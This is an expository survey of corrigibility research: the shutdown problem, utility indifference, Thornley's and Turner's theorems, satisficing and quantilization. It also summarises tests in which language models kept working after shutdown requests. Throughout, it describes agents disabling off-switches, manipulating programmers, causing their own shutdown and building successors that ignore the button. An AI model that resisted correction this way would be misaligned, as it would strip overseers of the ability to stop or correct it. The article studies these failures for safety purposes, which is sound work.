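# Satisficing, quantilization and other alternatives to expected utility maximisation for corrigible agents

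## Corrigible agents and expected utility maximisation

An artificial agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its designers' attempts to correct it, alter it or switch it off. The term comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. Decision theory usually models a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, which means it scores outcomes and always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. This conflicts with corrigibility because such an agent will usually score higher if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off.

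Researchers have taken two approaches. Some keep maximisation and look for a utility function that gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown. Others look for an agent that optimises less, for example by accepting the first result that is good enough. It is not obvious that such an agent will also accept shutdown, because the two properties are defined separately and an argument for one may not support the other.

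### Utility functions and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

*EU(a)* = Σ *P(o; a)* × *U(o)*

Here *P(o; a)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the largest sum.

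In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, which gives an expected utility of 4, so a maximiser carries the umbrella. If carrying it instead has utility 4, and leaving it has utility 2 in rain and 8 in sunshine, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving it now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, which causes trouble when designers have to decide how much utility to assign to a shutdown.

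John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where such numbers can come from. They began with an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield outcomes with known probabilities, and set four conditions. In the versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives, these are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
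- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two ranks higher.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique once its zero and unit are fixed. The theorem concerns only the pattern of preferences, so the agent need not store utilities or compute averages. Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must meet all four conditions, including completeness. But an agent that violates any one of them is not an expected utility maximiser in this sense, so a designer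 could depart from maximisation by dropping any of the four.

### A factory agent and 100 paperclips

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a factory and asks it for 100 paperclips. The agent can choose among five plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Expected clips | Chance of at least 100 | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual routine | 90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B: better schedule | 105 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
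| C: overtime | 115 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| D: buying up all local wire | 130 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| E: disabling the off-switch and seizing factories | 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The number of clips is a proxy utility, the score the designers gave the agent, which only approximates what they care about. It leaves out harm, which only plan E causes (1,000 units). The last column is a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that people trust to be fairly safe. It can be read as how often an ordinary human manager would choose each plan.

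An agent that maximises expected clips picks E, by a million to 130. It also picks E, by 0.9999 to 0.98, if the designers score it on its chance of making at least 100 clips. Neither choice requires malice, because a switched-off factory makes no more clips, so a plan that removes the possibility of shutdown gains a little on both measures.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues require at least four behaviours of a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it creates new systems or modifies itself, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

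Putting the off-switch behind a locked door would not make the factory agent corrigible, even if the lock held. The agent would still rank E highest and would keep looking for a way through the door. Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist. They argue that it is dangerous to run code that searches for ways around its programmers, even when everybody expects the search to fail, so they distrust designs that add penalties for deception to a goal that rewards it.

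To get a problem small enough for mathematics, they reduce correction to one button that stops the agent. The model has three steps. The agent takes an action; the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which; the agent takes a final action. The programmers have two utility functions to work with. One, *U*<sub>N</sub>, covers normal operation and is a first attempt at writing down their goals, so they do not trust it. The other, *U*<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function *U* that meets five desiderata:

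1. *U* gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. *U* gives it no incentive to prevent them from pressing the button.
3. *U* gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. *U* gives it an incentive to build subagents and successor agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>.

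Plan E breaks the second of these. The third matters because an agent that scores well when it is off could do deliberate damage to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. The fourth concerns successor agents, meaning agents that another agent builds, delegates to or turns itself into. Without it, the factory agent could stop on request while purchasing software it wrote earlier keeps buying wire.

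Soares and colleagues acknowledge that adding a shutdown button to a machine would not solve AI safety. A weak program is easy to stop, but shutdown becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code or talking its programmers out of using it. "Shut down" also needs a definition. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger bystanders if it let go of the heavy machinery at once, but if it first took down everything it had started, parts of it would have to stay active for hours or days. The fourth and fifth desiderata also conflict, since checking that every successor obeys the button takes time and effort, and the list does not specify how much *U*<sub>N</sub> the agent should give up for it. None of the combinations the paper examines meets all five desiderata.

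The list is still in use. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates its five items almost unchanged and proposes a way to alter an arbitrary goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents an impossibility result for reward maximisers as a failure to satisfy all five at once. Other work has narrowed the question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside deception and the repair of safety measures, and replaces the older paper's shutdown button with a shutdown request. It also drops the ban on causing the request, because an agent whose actions are leading to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage someone to stop it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley keeps that ban. In the short formulation closest to his, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request, neither prevents nor causes the request,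 and otherwise does its task well.

The short form does not mention utility, which is an advantage for anyone who doubts maximisation. By contrast, four of the five items on the 2015 list concern what a utility function gives an incentive for, and the fifth requires the agent to maximise one. Near the end of the same paper, however, Soares and colleagues suggest that solutions may involve "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely". They add that it is not yet clear what sort of framework could replace it, and they propose no candidate.

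How radical that suggestion is depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can include the agent's whole history, including every option it turned down, then any consistent pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, and an agent that behaves consistently can't abandon utility maximisation. The suggestion is substantive when the utility function ranks results in the world, such as the number of clips in a warehouse. Maximising that kind of function leads to plan E.

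### Four meanings of "bounded"

Mild optimisation is the general name for designs meant to pursue a goal without searching for the most extreme way of attaining it. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. It should paint one car and stop, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that most methods of limiting optimisation have not yet been tested in frontier models. The exception it names is a form of short-sighted training in which a trusted overseer rewards good planning.

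People describe these agents as "suboptimal" or "bounded", and either word can mean at least four things.

A bounded target puts a stopping point in the agent's decision rule. The designers might tell the factory agent to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of 100 clips. An agent that accepts any option whose score passes a set threshold is a satisficer. Plans B, C, D and E all pass this threshold, so the agent may settle on the better schedule, but the rule gives it no reason to avoid E. Arbital likewise criticises thresholds in general for permitting mild solutions without excluding extreme ones.

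An agent with bounded utility still maximises expected utility, but the utility of any outcome has an upper limit. For example, the factory agent could get a utility of 1 if it makes at least 100 clips and 0 if it makes fewer. Once it has made 100, more clips add no utility. But its expected utility equals its chance of success, which it can nearly always raise by using more resources. E's expected utility is 0.0199 higher than D's, and any positive margin is enough for a maximiser to prefer E. Bounded utility is easy to confuse with a bounded target because the English instruction for both is "make at least 100 clips", but a satisficer may pick B, while the maximiser with bounded utility has to pick E.

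A bounded departure from trusted behaviour limits how far the agent may stray from what people already do, whatever its goal. A quantilizer does this by drawing at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, with actions ranked by proxy utility. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very probably safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. An agent that drew straight from the last column of the factory table would choose E once in 10,000 tries on average. This works even if nobody knows that E is harmful, as long as trusted people almost never do it, but it requires finding a base distribution that deserves the trust.

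Bounded computation is a limit on the machine. Of the four, it does least for corrigibility. The economist Herbert Simon studied satisficing because real decision-makers have limited time and limited powers of deliberation; his agents think until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, wanted a standard that would tell a designer which program to build. Write *V* for the expected utility of what an agent does. A perfectly rational agent has the best behaviour there is:

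*f*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax *V(f)*, over all possible mappings *f* from observations to actions

No real computer can run it, since the calculation takes time and the world moves on meanwhile. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program that its machine *M* can run:

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax *V(l, M)*, over all programs *l* that run on *M*

Both lines use argmax, which picks the highest-scoring candidate, but the second has a smaller set of candidates. For a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the best expected results under tournament conditions among those that fit. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a six-second deadline, the procedure with quality 0.5 is optimal under their theorem for fixed deadlines. If the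 processor were twice as fast, the one with quality 0.7 would be optimal.

The same thing would happen in the factory. If no program that fits on the controller can carry out plan E, the bounded-optimal program does something tamer, and it remains tame until the company upgrades the hardware. Even before an upgrade, slow hardware may not keep the program tame. In this framework the designer uses the utility function to compare programs, and the agent need not contain it, so the best available program can be a short routine that disables the off-switch on its first step without any deliberation.

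One reply comes from *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post that considers an agent whose goal includes using little computation. Searching through strategies lowers this agent's utility, so it may stop early and behave mildly while still maximising its own expected utility. In the factory, this could work with the capped score, where moving from D to E gains only 0.0199 and a modest search penalty would cancel the gain. With a score that counts clips, the gain is close to a million, far too large for a modest penalty to cancel. The penalty also discourages only plans that are hard to find, so it may not deter the agent from disabling an off-switch that designers have put where anyone can reach it.

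## Why expected utility maximisers resist correction

The obvious way to stop a maximiser from guarding its off-switch is to give it some utility for shutting down. Soares and colleagues show that the agent has a reason to prevent the switch from being pressed if this utility is too low, and to cause it to be pressed if the utility is too high. They also examine a formula that sets the amount automatically, but it creates other problems.

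### How much utility to give a shutdown

In their simplest design, the agent's utility is given by *U*<sub>N</sub>, the utility function for normal operation, if the programmers don't press the shutdown button. If they do press it, the agent gets a fixed utility *c* for shutting down and less than *c* for anything else, so it always shuts down. The problem arises before then, while the agent is uncertain whether the button will be pressed, because it weighs *c* against the utility it could get from normal operation.

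Suppose the factory agent expects a score of 100 from a normal run and puts the chance of a press at 0.5. For 10 points' worth of effort it could talk the programmers out of pressing, which would cut the chance to 0.1. For the same effort it could alarm them, which would raise the chance to 0.9. With these invented numbers, its expected utilities are:

| Action | Chance of a press | Score if no press | *c* = 50 | *c* = 100 | *c* = 120 |
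|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 110 |
| Talk the programmers out of it | 0.1 | 90 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| Alarm the programmers | 0.9 | 90 | 54 | 99 | 117 |

At *c* = 50 the agent pays 10 points to keep the button unpressed, and at *c* = 120 it pays 10 points to get the button pressed. Theorem 1 in the paper covers the low case. For any action that costs something under *U*<sub>N</sub> and makes a press less likely, there is a threshold for *c* below which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone:

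threshold = *v* − (*p* × *χ*) / *δ*

Here *v* is the score after the manipulation if no press follows (90), *p* is the chance of no press if the agent does nothing (0.5), *χ* is the cost of the manipulation (10), and *δ* is how much the manipulation adds to the chance of no press (0.4). The threshold is 77.5. Theorem 2 is the mirror image for actions that make a press more likely, and its threshold in this example is 102.5.

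When *c* is between 77.5 and 102.5, the agent leaves the button alone, but only because manipulation lowers its score so much. If the penalty were 1 point, the safe range would be 97.75 to 100.25, and with no penalty *c* would have to be exactly 100. Soares and colleagues therefore set *c* equal to the most the agent could score without a press. This works in a toy model, but the designers of a real agent would not know that maximum in advance, and it would change. If an agent that starts out indifferent to the button wins a lottery, it has more to lose from a shutdown, so it tries to prevent a press. If its prospects collapse, it does better by getting itself switched off.

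### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed making the payment for shutdown move with the agent's prospects. Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits him with the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues analyse a variation on it:

*U* = *U*<sub>N</sub> if there is no press

*U* = *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f(a)* if there is a press

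*f(a)* = *E*[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − *E*[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

*U*<sub>S</sub> is the utility function that rewards shutting down, *a* is the agent's action before the programmers decide, and *E*[ ] is the expected value given what follows the bar. The correction term *f* adds a bonus equal to the utility the agent expected without a press and subtracts a penalty equal to the utility it expected from shutting down.

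In the factory, suppose the agent expects 100 from working and 10 from shutting down. Then *f* is 90, and pressing the button gives the agent 10 + 90 = 100, the same as not pressing it. If the agent first gives up 10 points to persuade the programmers, it expects 90 from working, *f* falls to 80, and pressing the button also gives it 90. Its expected utility drops from 100 to 90 whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves the programmers alone.

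In general, the expected utility of any first action equals *E*[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*], however likely a press may be (Theorem 4). So the agent won't give up any of this expected utility to change the probability of a press. Once a press has happened, no later action can alter *f*, so the agent maximises *U*<sub>S</sub> and shuts down.

### Successors that ignore the button

Before a press, however, *U*<sub>S</sub> plays no part in the agent's calculation. Suppose the factory agent has to write software to run heavy machinery. Software that halts the machines safely after a press takes slightly longer to write, so the agent expects a utility of 99 from working and 10 from shutting down. Software that ignores the button is quicker to write, and with it the agent expects 100 from working and −1,000 from shutting down, because the machines would keep running.

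The correction term *f* offsets that disaster in the agent's utility. For the careful software *f* is 89, and the agent gets 99 with or without a press. For the quick software *f* is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the agent gets 100 with or without a press, so it writes the quick software. According to Theorem 6, the agent makes this choice however small the saving under *U*<sub>N</sub> and however large the loss under *U*<sub>S</sub>. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so a self-modifying agent would have no incentive to keep its shutdown function.

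Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of *U*<sub>S</sub>, which makes the bonus larger when the shutdown case is made worse. The agent could instead ignore later changes to the bonus, but its future versions will use a different correction term, so it would disapprove of them and have a reason to interfere with them.

Soares and colleagues think this failure is hard to separate from the method. A true *U*<sub>N</sub> maximiser would also take the one-point saving, whatever happened to the off-switch, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the switch is pressed must do the same. Their demand for obedient successors therefore conflicts directly with their demand for normal performance.

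### Managing the news

The other failure comes from conditioning on "no press". Suppose *U*<sub>N</sub> gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the absence of a press is not evidence about how the coin landed, so *E*[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expectation is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. The chance of heads is still 50%, but the correction term now adds to every tails run the 10 points that the agent would have earned from heads.

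Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. It breaks the rule against causing a press. Conversely, if somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it, which would break the rule against preventing a press. The same incentive is more dangerous when the stakes are higher. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that the programmers press the button. If it expects them to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers.

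A related design fails in a similar way. It drops the correction term and gives the two utility functions fixed weights, say 0.75 and 0.25, whatever the real chance that the button is pressed. In an example from Arbital, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The fixed weights then make the agent evaluate its options as if the chance of impact were 25%.

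Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed replacing the fixed weight with the agent's real estimate of the chance of a press, and looking for an action that is still best given the estimate that action produces. In a simple version of this rule, the asteroid case may have no such action, because each plan for the button changes the estimate and so makes a different plan best. In the version they proposed, the agent evaluates a press as if something outside the situation had set the button, which cuts the button's link to its usual causes. The agent should then gain nothing by tying the button to the asteroid. Arbital reports a suspicion that this agent may still misbehave, because it ignores real correlations between the button and other events and so may give the actual world a probability at or near zero. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve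 the news problem. They expect the successor problem to be harder, though later researchers claim to have utility functions that handle it.

### Thornley's theorem

The results above concern agents that maximise a utility function built from two parts. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a result that does not assume a utility function. His agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability *g*. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. Either attempt changes only the probability of a press.

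He assumes six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses the prediction to work out what its present actions lead to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care whether it tried to influence the button, if everything else in the two histories is the same.
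- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent finds equally good leaves it indifferent.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it.

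In the proof, Backward Induction turns each option into a gamble between "pressed" and "unpressed". The two indifference conditions ensure that the attempt itself doesn't count against the agent's prospects, so the three gambles differ only in their odds. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers "unpressed" prefers the gamble in which a press is least likely. Thornley also assumes that an agent never picks an option if it strictly prefers another available option.

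The six conditions do not include completeness. An agent that leaves some options unranked isn't an expected utility maximiser, but if it meets the conditions and ranks "unpressed" above "pressed" in a particular situation, it will still try to prevent the button from being pressed. Giving up one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is therefore not enough to make an agent safe, since safety also depends on how the agent departs from them.

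The theorem poses no problem for an agent with no preference between the two prospects, so Thornley asks how often an agent could lack one. Suppose an agent can have a short run or a long run, discovering 0 to 5 facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer among runs of equal length. There are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on the other options, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. For instance, if it were indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it would have to prefer a long run with 5 to that short run. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs, and by the first theorem each preference can become a reason to interfere with the button.

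An agent usually has to give up something to interfere with its shutdown button, but Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent can be willing to do so. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it is also indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after an idle day, then it prefers finding no facts today and 101 tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down tomorrow. It would therefore give up the 50 facts to stay on. More patient agents would give up more, and impatient ones are less useful.

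The remaining option is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, which would break the third condition on the list. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. Trainers might punish the agent for blocking a person's path to the button but leave it willing to mislead people about its behaviour, build a decoy button or enlist another agent. Or the aversion might be general but weak, and fail when the agent meets a larger opportunity than any it met in training. He finds no condition that designers could clearly break in a useful agent and that would clearly make the agent safer if broken. Utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence, which leads to the problems described above, and his own later design gives up completeness.

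### One ranking for two environments

Designers may also want to redirect an agent without switching it off. *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, by the AI researcher Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), examines this kind of correction (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern). In his example, an agent ends up in one of three places, A, B or C, and gets its reward at the end. At the start, it can disable correction and go where it likes. If it doesn't, humans replace its policy with one that leads to a place they choose. Turner calls the agent strictly corrigible to the new policy if disabling correction is never among its best options.

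If the reward depends only on which place the agent reaches, strict corrigibility is impossible. An agent that has disabled correction can reach all three places, including the one the humans wanted, so disabling correction never leaves it worse off. The designers can at best make the agent indifferent, and they can do this for every choice the humans might make only if A, B and C all have the same reward, which leaves the agent with no goal.

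The reward could also rank every ending in which the humans corrected the agent above every ending in which they didn't. The agent would then accept correction. But if the humans wouldn't step in unless the agent manipulated them, the same ranking would give it a reason to do so. An agent that satisfies the axioms keeps the same ranking of endings when its environment changes, and Turner argues that no single ranking produces the wanted behaviour in both environments.

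The scope of this result is disputed. Turner says in the discussion under the post that he proved it only for this particular decision process. One commenter replied with a version of utility indifference in which the agent, when corrected, receives the difference between the most reward it could have got under the old reward function and the most it can get under the new one. The agent would then gain nothing by disabling correction or manipulating the humans. Turner answered that manipulation would still tie for best, so the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

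Another commenter argued that the proof assumes a reward that depends only on the final state. A reward that depends on the whole path can penalise any path on which the agent disabled correction. Turner had proposed a similar reward himself and called it hacky, since the designers simply pick out the bad action and forbid it. The commenter seems to be right that Turner's proof shows corrigibility conflicting only with goals about end states, not with goals about whole paths.

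### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the theorems but questions what they imply about the agents people will build. He challenges the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

The informal case for that claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, and staying on may serve one, such as making clips, but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Whether the agent resists being switched off depends on all its goals and how much weight it gives each, and the usual argument includes no premise about either. Catastrophes also interfere with a great many goals, so an argument that works for ordinary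 situations may fail for catastrophic ones.

Thorstad argues against Thornley using the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. The dog has one preference unconditionally and another conditional on a request. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask, and argues that a request can change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the danger may now prefer to be off. It also changes the history, because ignoring a request is different from acting when there was none, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between the two. That agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

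Treating a request to stop as evidence of danger gives an agent reason to comply only if the danger matters to its goal. A clip maximiser can learn something about its programmers from such a request, but very little about clips. Soares and colleagues give a similar warning about agents that are uncertain of their own utility function. One that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and learns from them what that involves, might find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more and still resist when they try to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

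The argument from respect for requests is stronger, but it relies on the kind of aversion that Thornley thinks trainers could not verify. Thorstad answers that trainers need to instil that specific aversion only if the agent would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe, and that assuming it would ignore them is much bolder than assuming it is imperfectly aligned. The disagreement is about how much regard for human requests ordinary training produces.

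Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and show that most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. For each function that favours shutdown, they can swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, the swapped function favours staying on. Thorstad objects that training does constrain behaviour in new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

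### Shutdown tests on language models

Tests on language models give some evidence of what ordinary training produces. In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

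When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same kind of environment. DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, the clearer instructions eliminated resistance in all three models the team retested, even when the prompt said they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

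The newest of these tests uses ordinary work instead of a purpose-built puzzle. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserts a shutdown request into a recorded session to see what the model does next. It tested seven models on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' conversations. With six wordings of the request and ten positions in each session, this came to 63,000 trials. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

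Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The authors also ran the benchmarks without the signature check, and planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. On Terminal-Bench the results were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on planted requests (of 32) |
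|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A low rate in the middle column is not always good, because Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for genuine requests but also stopped for most of the fake ones. Some of the refusals were reasonable caution. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, although few of those models used the check.

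Other refusals are harder to excuse because they came after the model had confirmed the signature. These made up 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, or slightly under 1% of all SWE-chat trials. In some of them, the model said it wanted to finish or submit its work. The figure may overstate resistance, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses the model agreed to stop but sent the command for postponing.

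### Agents that are not explicit maximisers

Nobody gave these models a utility function, and they have not necessarily acquired one by becoming capable. The usual argument that they must have is that an agent which violates the axioms of expected utility theory is open to exploitation. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post, points out that this argument is not a theorem and needs substantive premises that may well be false. The tests measure behaviour directly, so they do not depend on the argument. They show that a system without an explicit utility function can evade a shutdown to complete a task.

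Google DeepMind's diagnosis does not refute the 2015 argument on this point. As Arbital explains, the maximiser in that argument resists because being shut down would leave its goal less well fulfilled, not because it has a separate wish to survive. An unfinished task can give a language model the same reason to resist. *ShutdownMod* found that the request announcing that the task had been cancelled drew the least resistance in all three datasets, which fits this explanation.

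The effect of clearer instructions fits the theory less well. A maximiser with a fixed goal would treat a clearer instruction as one more fact about its programmers. Most of the models changed their behaviour, which looks more like Thorstad's conditional preferences. The rates of resistance also fit poorly with Thornley's theorem, in which agents reliably choose what they prefer. Most of these models resisted occasionally, and more in some settings than in others.

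The tests also leave out much of the shutdown problem. Biyani and colleagues mostly measure whether a model stops when asked, and do not measure how much it would sacrifice to prevent the request or whether it would build successors that stop. Their benchmark trials did not execute the models' commands, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum essay, defends the pessimism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and two of his co-authors worked, but grants that people are right to be wary of great confidence about something that has never happened. The same caution applies to reassuring results from models that had few ways to resist.

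For trained agents, the learning rule can matter as much as the goal. Arbital summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on two standard reinforcement-learning methods, in which an agent learns from reward how valuable each situation is. A Q-learning agent values a situation by the best next step available, so being interrupted there doesn't teach it to stay away. A Sarsa agent uses the rewards it received, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to the Sarsa update removes this difference. But neither agent can modify itself, so the result does not help with successors that ignore the button.

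## Satisficing: accepting any plan that is good enough

A maximiser chooses plan E because E scores highest, whether its lead is a hundredth or a million. An agent that stopped at the first adequate plan would ignore such margins. Herbert Simon described such agents in the 1950s. He was studying how people and firms make decisions rather than machine safety, but his rule is an obvious candidate to replace maximisation.

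### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that a maximiser has to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and usually attach probabilities to them. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often use a much cruder scale, on which a satisfactory outcome is worth 1 and an unsatisfactory one is worth 0. The boundary between the two is the aspiration level, such as the $15,000 that a house owner might decide is an acceptable price.

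One objection is that a rational owner would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that a two-valued scale can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The second reply fits the factory example better, because the designers have little use for a hundred-and-first clip.

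Under this rule, the agent first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. Similarly, a chess player picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and tries another move if one of the replies spoils it. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. There were about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, but examining fewer than 100 was enough. In 1956 he named the behaviour "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

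Once the search succeeds, the agent has no reason to continue, because every possible result of its action already has the top value. This makes satisficing attractive to anyone who wants a mild agent, but it depends on certainty that the plan will meet the target. An agent that followed Simon's rule literally would reject all five of the factory's plans, since even plan E has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to make 100 clips. To use the rule when outcomes are uncertain, a designer has to decide how to treat the chance of failure.

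### Three ways to ask for 100 clips

There are at least three options. The agent can accept any plan whose expected number of clips is 100 or more. It can maximise the probability of making at least 100. Or it can maximise an expected score that has a cap, so that 100 clips and a million clips both score 100, while a miss scores 0. On the factory's plans, these give:

| Plan | Expected clips | Expected clips at least 100? | Chance of at least 100 | Expected capped score |
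|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual routine | 90 | no | 0.20 | 20 |
| B: better schedule | 105 | yes | 0.95 | 95 |
| C: overtime | 115 | yes | 0.97 | 97 |
| D: buying up all local wire | 130 | yes | 0.98 | 98 |
| E: disabling the off-switch and seizing factories | 1,000,000 | yes | 0.9999 | 99.99 |

The threshold rule accepts B, C, D and E. The other two rules select E, and they are equivalent because the capped score is the probability multiplied by 100.

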